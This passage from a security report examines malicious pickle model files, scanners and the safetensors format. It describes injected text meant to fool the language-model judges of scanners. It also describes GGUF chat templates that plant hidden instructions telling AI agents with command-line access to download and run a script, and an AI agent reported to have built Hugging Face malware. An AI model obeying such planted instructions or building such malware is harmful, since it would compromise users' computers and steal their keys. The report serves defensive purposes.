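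These figures are rough because both rates come from curated samples. PickleScan's comes from files that Hugging Face had either labeled "unsafe" or had no valid result for, and these are probably harder to judge than most. The test also seems to have counted as alarms files that Hugging Face would label "caution" rather than "unsafe". On the live site, 34% of files with a scan result were labeled "caution" and only 0.2% were labeled "unsafe", so PickleScan's false-positive rate depends largely on which labels count as alarms.

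Even a scanner with a low false-positive rate raises mostly false alarms when malicious files are rare. If the 9,544 models were malicious as often as the 105,000 in the field study, about four would be malicious. DITTO would then flag about 71 files, and roughly 1 in 18 of its warnings would be right, compared with about 1 in 600 for PickleScan. *I Don't Care How You Hide It* reports that its static scanners together flagged 565 of 10,000 models, but the researchers found only eight malicious ones when they inspected those flagged.

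Companies that sell scanners disagree about how to respond. JFrog (2025) examined the models that Hugging Face had marked "unsafe" after pickle scanning and concluded that more than 96% were false positives. It also counted over 28,000 models marked "suspicious", including a legitimate one with three million downloads a month, and argued that users had learned to ignore the label. Its scanner therefore tries to determine what a file's code does before raising an alarm.

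Protect AI prefers to flag any file that can run code, even if the code looks harmless, because attackers can disguise harmful code. By April 2025 it had reported 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. This policy is closer to what a sound scanner would do, but it leaves users with far more warnings to interpret than JFrog's policy does. JFrog's policy gives attackers a better chance of avoiding a warning by making a malicious file look ordinary. Both companies have a commercial interest in their own approach.

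### Running the model instead

The main alternative to static scanning is to run the model and watch what it does. ModelShield, the detector in *I Don't Care How You Hide It*, loads a model in a separate process and gives it made-up input, such as a random image. It records the model's requests to the operating system and checks them for 195 patterns of harmful behavior, such as reading a password file and then sending data to another computer.

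ModelShield raised no false alarms on Kellas and colleagues' models, and its 37 misses had these causes:

| Reason | Files |
|---|---|
| The file ran but did nothing malicious | 23 |
| A required package was missing | 5 |
| The attack was written for Windows, and ModelShield runs on Linux | 4 |
| The attack code was broken or incomplete | 4 |
| The original label was wrong | 1 |

The researchers argue that the classifier didn't fail to recognize harmful behavior in any of these cases, since none occurred during the test. That describes the classifier fairly, but it doesn't help users much. The five files that needed missing packages would have attacked anyone who had those packages, and the four for Windows would have attacked Windows users. ModelShield detected the five once the researchers had installed the missing packages. An attacker could exploit the same gap by writing code that waits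 for a certain date or kind of input.

The static scanners caught most of these files because they can flag a file even if its attack fails. In the sample of 10,000 models, ModelShield detected five of the eight malicious models that static scanners had flagged. Two of the other three crashed the loading software before the attack could start, and the third read a sensitive file but did nothing further with it.

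ModelShield took 12.3 seconds to process a typical model, compared with 2.5 seconds or less for the static tools. One copy can process about 4,900 models a day, and a large hub could run many copies. The researchers see the two methods as complementary and recommend using both.

### Old attacks and new ones

The field study also shows how much a scanner's score can depend on when people wrote the attacks. The same versions of four scanners did very differently on Kellas and colleagues' older collection and on the 41 malicious models from spring 2026:

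| Scanner | Caught in the older collection, of 84 | Caught in spring 2026, of 41 |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 75 (89%) | 12 (29%) |
| PickleScan | 79 (94%) | 23 (56%) |
| ModelAudit | 82 (98%) | 38 (93%) |
| Fickling | 2 (2%) | 33 (80%) |

Fickling is the exception because it couldn't read the PyTorch archives that made up much of the older collection. ModelScan and PickleScan did worse on the newer files partly because their lists lacked some of the functions those files used, such as ones that open network connections, and partly because the scanners couldn't read some of the formats. The claim that most attacks use well-known functions was true of the older collection, but these results suggest it may no longer be true.

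ModelAudit's three misses were all files that made it hang. Treating a timeout as a rejection would have stopped all 41. However, its high detection rate came with many false positives, as it also flagged 91 of the 252 benign models in the older collection.

### Attackers who test first

An attacker can download the public scanners and run them on a file before releasing it. *I Don't Care How You Hide It* assumes that attackers do this. A scanner's miss rate then understates the risk, because the attacker can discard every version that the scanner catches. If a scanner misses 3.2% of attacks and an attacker tries 100 unrelated versions, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.968^100, or about 96%. Real versions wouldn't be unrelated, but an attacker who reads the scanner's code can also do better than guessing.

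Keeping a scanner's code secret makes this harder but doesn't prevent it, because Hugging Face shows its scanners' verdicts next to each file. Trail of Bits uploaded a malicious test file in 2025, and the site's scanners didn't flag it. The file would have replaced the model a user wanted with another from the internet.

At least one attack suggests that real attackers read the research. On March 27, 2026, somebody uploaded a file to Hugging Face that gave a remote attacker control of any computer that loaded it. It was packaged in an old format that many scanners can't open, one of the routes Liu and colleagues had described the year before. The site's scanners didn't flag the file, and it was downloaded 108 times in the three days before ModelShield flagged it. The researchers believe this is the first documented use of the technique outside research.

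One case doesn't show that such attackers are common. Most of the 41 malicious models in the study were made much less carefully, and at least one static scanner recognized nearly all of them. But when a scan removes careless attacks, careful ones make up a larger share of those that pass, and careful attackers are more likely to do serious damage.

### Can text in a file mislead the judge?

DITTO's language model reads a record that includes text written by the file's author, such as the arguments to a function. An attacker could use that text to argue that the file is harmless. In a preliminary test, Qin and colleagues put an attack among more than 800 harmless operations, along with a note telling the language model to ignore any warnings. DITTO still caught the attack and flagged the note as deceptive. The researchers acknowledge that a more sophisticated attempt, written for a particular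 language model, might succeed.

Other language models have been easier to fool. *ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) found that text added to ordinary malicious programs changed one model's verdict to benign in 30 of 35 cases, and that a more careful prompt only roughly halved the number of benign verdicts. These programs weren't pickle files, and the model was given different evidence from the model in DITTO, so the rate can't be applied there. But the result does show that a single successful defense is weak evidence of resistance.

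DITTO's code is public, and anyone can download its default language model, so an attacker can practice attacks on an exact copy of the scanner. No published work seems to have tested DITTO against such an attacker. Ohayon and colleagues also did not test SafePickle against files with deliberately altered opcode frequencies, leaving that to future work.

### Scanning as one layer

People who defend imperfect scanning usually reply that nobody should rely on it alone. Ohayon and colleagues recommend combining several defenses, including sandboxes, monitoring and safer formats. JFrog gives the example of a model that Hugging Face had marked as safe, although loading it would download a second, malicious model. JFrog says its scanner would detect the suspicious request, and that a separate product, which controls what a company's computers may download, would block the second model even if the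 scanner failed.

Safeguards work best together when they fail for different reasons. If two safeguards each stop 90% of attacks independently, only 1% get past both. Two scanners with similar lists are much less useful together because they tend to miss the same files. The four scanners that Liu and colleagues tested, for example, mostly failed on the same loading routes. A static scanner and a runtime detector make a better pair, since the scanner can catch attacks that never run during a test and the detector can catch attacks that use unfamiliar names.

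Unlike scanning, isolation doesn't depend on recognizing the attack. A model in a sandbox with no passwords, private files or network connection can't steal much, even if every scanner was wrong about it. This protection lasts only while the model stays in the sandbox. If someone tests a model there for an hour and then moves it to an ordinary computer, the sandbox has served only as another detector, with the same weakness against delayed attacks as ModelShield.

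Choosing trusted publishers reduces the number of attacks that the other layers have to stop. Hugging Face lets publishers sign their uploads cryptographically, and points out that a signature guarantees a file's origin but not its safety. A signature also doesn't help if an attacker has stolen the publisher's signing key, or if the publisher unknowingly built on somebody else's malicious model. Scanning may catch a malicious file in these cases.

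### Decisions that a scan can support

An unsound scanner is most useful for deciding what to do with the files it flags. A hub can hold back a flagged file until a person reviews it. It shouldn't accuse the publisher on the basis of a flag alone, because only eight of 565 flagged models in the field study were malicious. A company can refuse a flagged file if a similar model is available elsewhere, since wrongly refusing a safe file then does little harm. Neither decision requires the scanner to catch every malicious file.

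Scans are also useful after a new attack becomes known. A hub can update its scanner and rescan every file it already has, which is much faster than asking millions of users to check their own copies. Old files need rescanning because the results from the day of upload don't reflect later updates to the scanner.

Decisions that depend on a pass need more care. A pass is a reasonable last check for somebody who already planned to load a model from a well-known publisher in a sandbox. It is not a good reason to turn off the sandbox or PyTorch's restricted loader, or to trust an unknown publisher. The risk depends on who is loading the file. A student trying out a popular model on a spare laptop mostly faces attacks aimed at everyone, which scanners have a fair chance of catching. A bank that keeps models on the same network as its customers' records may face an attacker who has tested a file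 against every public scanner, and a pass from those scanners is then almost no evidence that the file is safe.

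## Should executable model formats be abandoned?

People who share trained weights with strangers should stop using executable formats for them. A data-only format can hold the same weights, and nobody has to judge each file separately. Banning pickle altogether is harder to justify, because some models need more than weights and millions of people still download older files. A ban would also stop fewer attacks than it might seem, since an attacker can put code elsewhere in a download.

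Whoever creates a pickle file chooses which functions run when it loads, so somebody has to examine every file. A safetensors file supplies only names, sizes and numbers, and the same code loads all of them. Reviewers can study that code once, and when they find a bug, one fix protects everyone who updates. Language-theoretic security also recommends this approach, because a program can check that the whole input is valid before acting on any of it.

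### How a safetensors file is laid out

docs.rs' *Crate safetensors* specifies the format. The first eight bytes hold a whole number, N, which is the length of the header. The next N bytes are the header, in JSON. The rest of the file consists of the tensors' raw bytes, one tensor after another.

For each tensor, the header lists a name, a data type, a shape and two offsets that mark where the tensor's bytes begin and end, counting from the end of the header. It can also include plain-text notes. The header has no field for a function or class, so the loader has nothing to import or call.

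The loader's source code, in docs.rs' *safetensors/tensor.rs*, includes a complete example file of 84 bytes. Its first eight bytes encode the number 60, and this is its 60-byte header:

```json
{"test":{"dtype":"I32","shape":[2,2],"data_offsets":[0,16]}}
```

The file contains one tensor, called "test", with two rows and two columns of 32-bit integers. The remaining 16 bytes are all zero, so the tensor consists of four zeros. Before the loader returns anything, it makes these checks:

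| Check | In the example |
|---|---|
| The file has at least 8 bytes | It has 84 |
| The header is no longer than 100,000,000 bytes and fits in the file | It has 60 bytes and ends at byte 68 |
| The header is valid JSON with the expected fields | It is |
| The first tensor starts at offset 0, and each later one starts where the previous one ends | The only tensor starts at 0 |
| Each tensor needs exactly the number of bytes between its offsets | 2 × 2 numbers × 4 bytes = 16 |
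| The last tensor ends where the file ends | 8 + 60 + 16 = 84 |

If somebody changed the shape to two by three, the tensor would need 24 bytes, and the loader would reject the file because the offsets leave room for only 16. If somebody added one byte at the end, the file would be 85 bytes long and would fail the last check.

The loader reads a header of limited length and then does a little arithmetic for each tensor, so checking always finishes. The result doesn't depend on which packages the user has installed. Turing's theorem doesn't apply, because no part of the file describes a computation.

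The checks also limit how much memory a file's tensors can take up. Tensors can't overlap, and each must occupy exactly the bytes that its shape requires, so together they can't be larger than the file. Unlike a short pickle file, a short safetensors file therefore can't specify an enormous tensor.

If the loader works as designed, loading any safetensors file is harmless, since a malformed one only produces an error. Scanning these files for malicious code would therefore be unnecessary.

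Programs can still disagree about which files are valid. The specification requires the header to begin with a curly bracket, but that check is switched off in the reference loader, so it would apparently accept a header that begins with a space, which a stricter program would reject.

### The 2023 audit

In March 2023, two consultants from Trail of Bits, the firm behind Fickling, spent a week reviewing the safetensors library for EleutherAI, a research group that trains open models. Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues (2023) report the results in *EleutherAI, Hugging Face Safetensors Library Security Assessment*. The consultants read the source code, ran automated analysis tools and wrote tests that fed the library random inputs. They wanted to know whether an attacker could run code or crash the program, whether the loader checked its input thoroughly, and whether the specification was clear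 enough for different programs to handle files the same way.

They found ten problems, rating three as medium severity and none as high. They considered the library's memory safety strong, but its arithmetic, data handling and documentation weak.

In the version the consultants examined, the loader didn't check that the tensors filled the file, so anyone could append extra data. The consultants used this to make files valid in two formats at once. One program could load such a file as a safetensors model, while another loaded a different model from the same bytes. They published their report as a PDF that is also a ZIP archive containing four examples.

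The loader also multiplied a tensor's dimensions without checking whether the result was too large for its number type. A result that is too large wraps around to a smaller number, which could match the offsets even though the tensor's real size didn't. The program could then crash when it used the tensor. Hugging Face fixed both problems, and the last check in the table comes from the first fix.

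A month later, the consultants considered nine of the ten problems resolved, although for three Hugging Face had only added documentation or warnings. The tenth was that the loader accepts empty tensors. Hugging Face tried rejecting them, but had to reverse the change because PyTorch and other libraries produce models that contain them.

One problem handled through documentation is that the JSON standard doesn't specify what a program should do when the same name appears twice. Dahlgren and colleagues report that the reference loader rejected headers with duplicate names, while most other JSON readers silently keep either the first entry or the last. Two programs could therefore load different weights from one file. The consultants recommended replacing JSON in a future version and adding a signature and version number at the start of each file. The current format still uses JSON and begins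 with the header's length.

EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* announced that EleutherAI, Hugging Face and Stability AI could now move toward making safetensors their default format. A one-week review can't show that a library is free of flaws, and this one covered a version from early 2023. But the code that makes the checks in the table is only about 80 lines long, excluding the JSON reader. Reviewers can realistically examine that much code thoroughly, whereas nobody could review every function that a pickle file might call.

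### Who wants to drop pickle

Most people who want to replace pickle are asking for a different default rather than a ban. In April 2026, Hugging Face transferred safetensors to the PyTorch Foundation, an industry body within the Linux Foundation. Luc Georges and Lysandre Debut of Hugging Face called the move a step toward "using a safe serialization format everywhere by default" in the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026).

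According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), the risk of running malicious code was acceptable when machine learning was young, but not once sharing models became central to the field. Safetensors is now the default format on Hugging Face. The company is also working with PyTorch's developers so that PyTorch may use safetensors to save models, though it gave no date. That change could matter more than any advice to publishers, because many people use their library's default format.

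Liu and colleagues encourage publishers to choose safer formats and to use pickle only when they can't avoid it. They also think replacing pickle completely would take a lot of time and coordination.

Hugging Face has already removed one way of running strangers' code, though for datasets rather than models. Dataset publishers could once include a Python script that ran on the user's computer to load the data. According to trackr.live's *The Hugging Face Breach Is a Dataset-Pipeline RCE Wearing an AI Costume*, Hugging Face first required users' explicit permission to run these scripts, then removed support for them in July 2025. Researchers monitoring more than 176,000 datasets had found nine malicious scripts. The same step would be harder for models, because a model needs its network code every time it runs, whereas a dataset's publisher can usually run the script once and share the resulting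 data.

Safetensors has practical advantages too, which probably helped it spread among people who weren't worried about security. A program can use tensors directly from the disk without copying them, and can read one tensor without loading the rest. Hugging Face's *Safetensors documentation* includes a short script that lists the tensors in GPT-2, an early language model, after downloading only the header. Kellas and colleagues note that the developers of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1, three widely used families of language models, released them in safetensors.

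### Has the use of pickle declined?

The two main estimates of how common pickle is can't answer this, because they describe different groups of models:

| | Kellas and colleagues | Qin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories counted | Any age, with at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025 | Created between July 2025 and June 2026, with more than 1,000 monthly downloads |
| Number of repositories | 16,661 | 10,023 |
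| How the researchers identified pickle | File extensions | File extensions, then a scan result or a further check |
| Share containing pickle | About 44.9% | 9.3% |

Counting by file extension alone may overstate how many files need pickle. Qin and colleagues found 1,266 files whose extensions suggested pickle but which had no valid scan result from Hugging Face. They checked these files and found that 580, nearly half, didn't need pickle.

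The age of the models probably matters more, because the older count includes models from before September 2022, when Hugging Face released safetensors. Even if about one in ten new repositories had contained pickle every year since 2023, a count of all popular repositories in 2025 would still have found a larger share. Measuring a recent decline would require applying the same method to the models created in each year.

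Kellas and colleagues took ten measurements over about two years and found that downloads of repositories containing pickle were increasing. By the end, these repositories had more than 2.1 billion downloads a month. But about 1.7 billion of those were of repositories that also contained a safetensors version, and the figures don't show which file people loaded. Repositories with only pickle models had over 400 million downloads a month, which better indicates how many users still depend on the format.

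Publishers of new models still use pickle. Qin and colleagues found it in 929 recent repositories, including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. The most popular of the pickle models had 7.2 million monthly downloads.

### What safetensors can't hold

Pickle can save almost any Python object, while a safetensors file can hold only tensors and text metadata. This limit is rarely a problem for a well-known type of network, because the user's library already contains the network's code, the publisher supplies the settings in a separate text file, and the safetensors file supplies the weights.

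A model with its own Python classes is harder to convert. Its developers have to separate the weights from the rest of the object and write code that rebuilds it. They may also have to support files in the old format. The flair and YOLO models that PyTorch's restricted loader rejects would need this work.

Publishers also use pickle when they don't have to. Kellas and colleagues found modified versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 whose publishers had added a pickle file containing the training settings. Such settings are probably mostly numbers and text, which an ordinary text file could store.

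NVIDIA couldn't close a vulnerable loading route in NeMo without making the software unusable. After Liu and colleagues reported the flaw, the company entered it in a register of risks that its management had approved. Even a large company may therefore find it hard to stop loading pickle in software that already depends on it, but that doesn't show that new software needs pickle.

Kellas and colleagues expect the formats to coexist, because each has a different strength and different frameworks use them by default. They describe pickle as flexible, safetensors as secure, and GGUF, a format popular for running language models on personal computers, as efficient. The download figures support their expectation, although it also suits their project, since PickleBall is useful only while people still load pickle files. People will probably keep using pickle, but that isn't a reason to load a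 stranger's pickle file when a safetensors version exists.

### Someone has to open the old file

Converting a pickle model to safetensors usually carries the same risk as loading it. Dahlgren and colleagues found this risk in the conversion script that came with safetensors, which loaded PyTorch files without restrictions. The script's documentation correctly said that nobody could put arbitrary code in the new file, but it didn't warn users that malicious code in the old file could run on their computer during the conversion.

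Hugging Face responded by adding a warning and asking users to confirm before continuing. That is better than nothing, but people often convert a stranger's file because they don't trust it.

A hub can convert files for its users, but then it has to open files from strangers. The security company HiddenLayer has studied how an attacker could hijack Hugging Face's conversion service. An attack on such a service can be worse than one on a single laptop, because the service handles models from many publishers. Malicious code that runs during conversion could also change the weights before the converter saves them, and the resulting safetensors file would still be valid.

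A restricted loader avoids most of this danger, and the auditors suggested using one in the conversion script. PyTorch's restricted loader accepts the models in most of the popular pickle-only repositories that Kellas and colleagues surveyed. Unless the loader has flaws, a converter could use it to process those models without running arbitrary functions.

Ideally, the original developers would convert the remaining models. If a developer is no longer available, somebody else can convert the model on an isolated machine with no stored passwords or network access, and erase the machine after each file so that one model can't affect the next.

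Converting a model to safetensors doesn't remove the old pickle file. Kellas and colleagues note that publishers often keep the pickle version for people with older software, as Meta did with Llama 3.1. An attacker can also upload a new model that exists only as a pickle file. Software that loads pickle whenever it can't find a safetensors version still leaves users exposed, so it has to refuse pickle files by default.

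### Code beside the weights

Even if everybody stopped using pickle, a model could still come with ordinary Python files. Some models need them because their network is too new or unusual for the standard libraries. Users have to give permission for this code to run, but once they do, it can do anything their own programs can.

JFrog reported an attack of this kind on November 24, 2026. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), someone had uploaded a fake Llama model to Hugging Face with a settings file that pointed to malicious Python files. If a user allowed the repository's code to run, it would steal passwords and keys before the program read any weights. The fake model also had the same attack in two pickle files, which PyTorch's default loader would have blocked.

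About five hours later, the same account uploaded another malicious model, this time without weights. Hugging Face gave no warning. A pickle scanner would have found nothing to examine, and a rule requiring safetensors would have made no difference.

JFrog concluded that an AI agent had built and tested the attack. The agent's own computer ran it first, so the agent ended up publishing its own keys. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no other victims. The attack failed, but it would take little effort to repeat.

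Digregorio and colleagues argued that people who load bare weights may end up trusting a stranger's code anyway, and this case supports that argument. The code is in one respect harder to check than a pickle, because Python has loops and branches, which pickle's opcodes lack. Scanning these files is therefore as hard as analyzing ordinary programs.

Separating code from weights still helps. Most users of a standard model never need to allow extra code, and if they leave the permission off, the Python files do nothing. Users who do need the code can read it before they run it. ThreatRoundup advises them to do this and then keep using the exact version they read, so that later changes by the publisher don't affect them.

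### Instructions in a chat template

An attacker can also use a model's chat template, a small program that arranges a conversation into the exact text the model reads. Most language models come with one, and software normally runs it in a restricted environment where it can only produce text.

*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on November 26, 2026. The scan found five malicious GGUF models from two attackers, with 2,428 downloads in total. The title counts each download as a victim, although one person can download a model several times and a download doesn't mean the attack worked.

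In one campaign, the attacker hid a Windows program after the weights in two GGUF model files. Software that loads these files ignores anything there, so the program couldn't start by itself. The attacker later changed the chat templates so that the models would output a request for users to run a command that would extract and start the program. In the other campaign, a certain phrase in the user's message made the chat template add hidden instructions for any AI agent with command-line access to download and run a script.

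These files cause harm only if a person or an agent follows the instructions, so a scanner could correctly report that they are safe to load. The templates had also changed after the models were first uploaded, so a check on the day of upload could have missed the attack.

Five in more than three million is less reassuring than it sounds, because the total includes repositories without any GGUF files and the scan would have missed attacks that work differently. Düzgün also develops a tool that detects such files, which may influence how the post presents the danger.

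Safetensors would have prevented half of the first campaign, because its loader rejects files with extra bytes at the end, a fix made after the 2023 audit. Some data-only formats are therefore stricter than others. But safetensors models also come with chat templates, in a separate file, and Düzgün points out that an attacker can still use those.

A tool can at least remove data hidden in a GGUF file. The header shows which bytes belong to the tensors, so Düzgün's tool can copy those bytes into a clean file without changing the weights. There is no equally simple way to clean an arbitrary pickle file, because a harmful function call may also create part of the model.

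### How far to go

A network trained to misbehave is no safer in a safetensors file. The loader can confirm that a tensor contains four integers, but not that they are the correct values. Dahlgren and colleagues note that the loader doesn't reject values such as infinity either.

Dropping pickle would therefore not stop several kinds of attack, but it would remove the one in which opening a weights file is enough to give an attacker control of a computer. The other attacks described here need something more, such as permission to run extra code, a user who follows strange instructions, or an agent with too much access. Users and companies can set rules about these more easily than they can judge the contents of a pickle file.

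The case for abandoning pickle depends on how it is used. A researcher who saves an experiment and reloads it on the same computer gains little from changing formats, because the file comes from a trusted source. A public hub would gain much more, and most publishers of new models already manage without pickle. A hub could reasonably require safetensors for new uploads of ordinary weights and make exceptions for models that need more, with a clear warning that loading them runs the publisher's code. Old pickle models could stay available through a restricted loader. The exceptions would have to stay rare, because people who often have to switch off a protection tend to leave it off.
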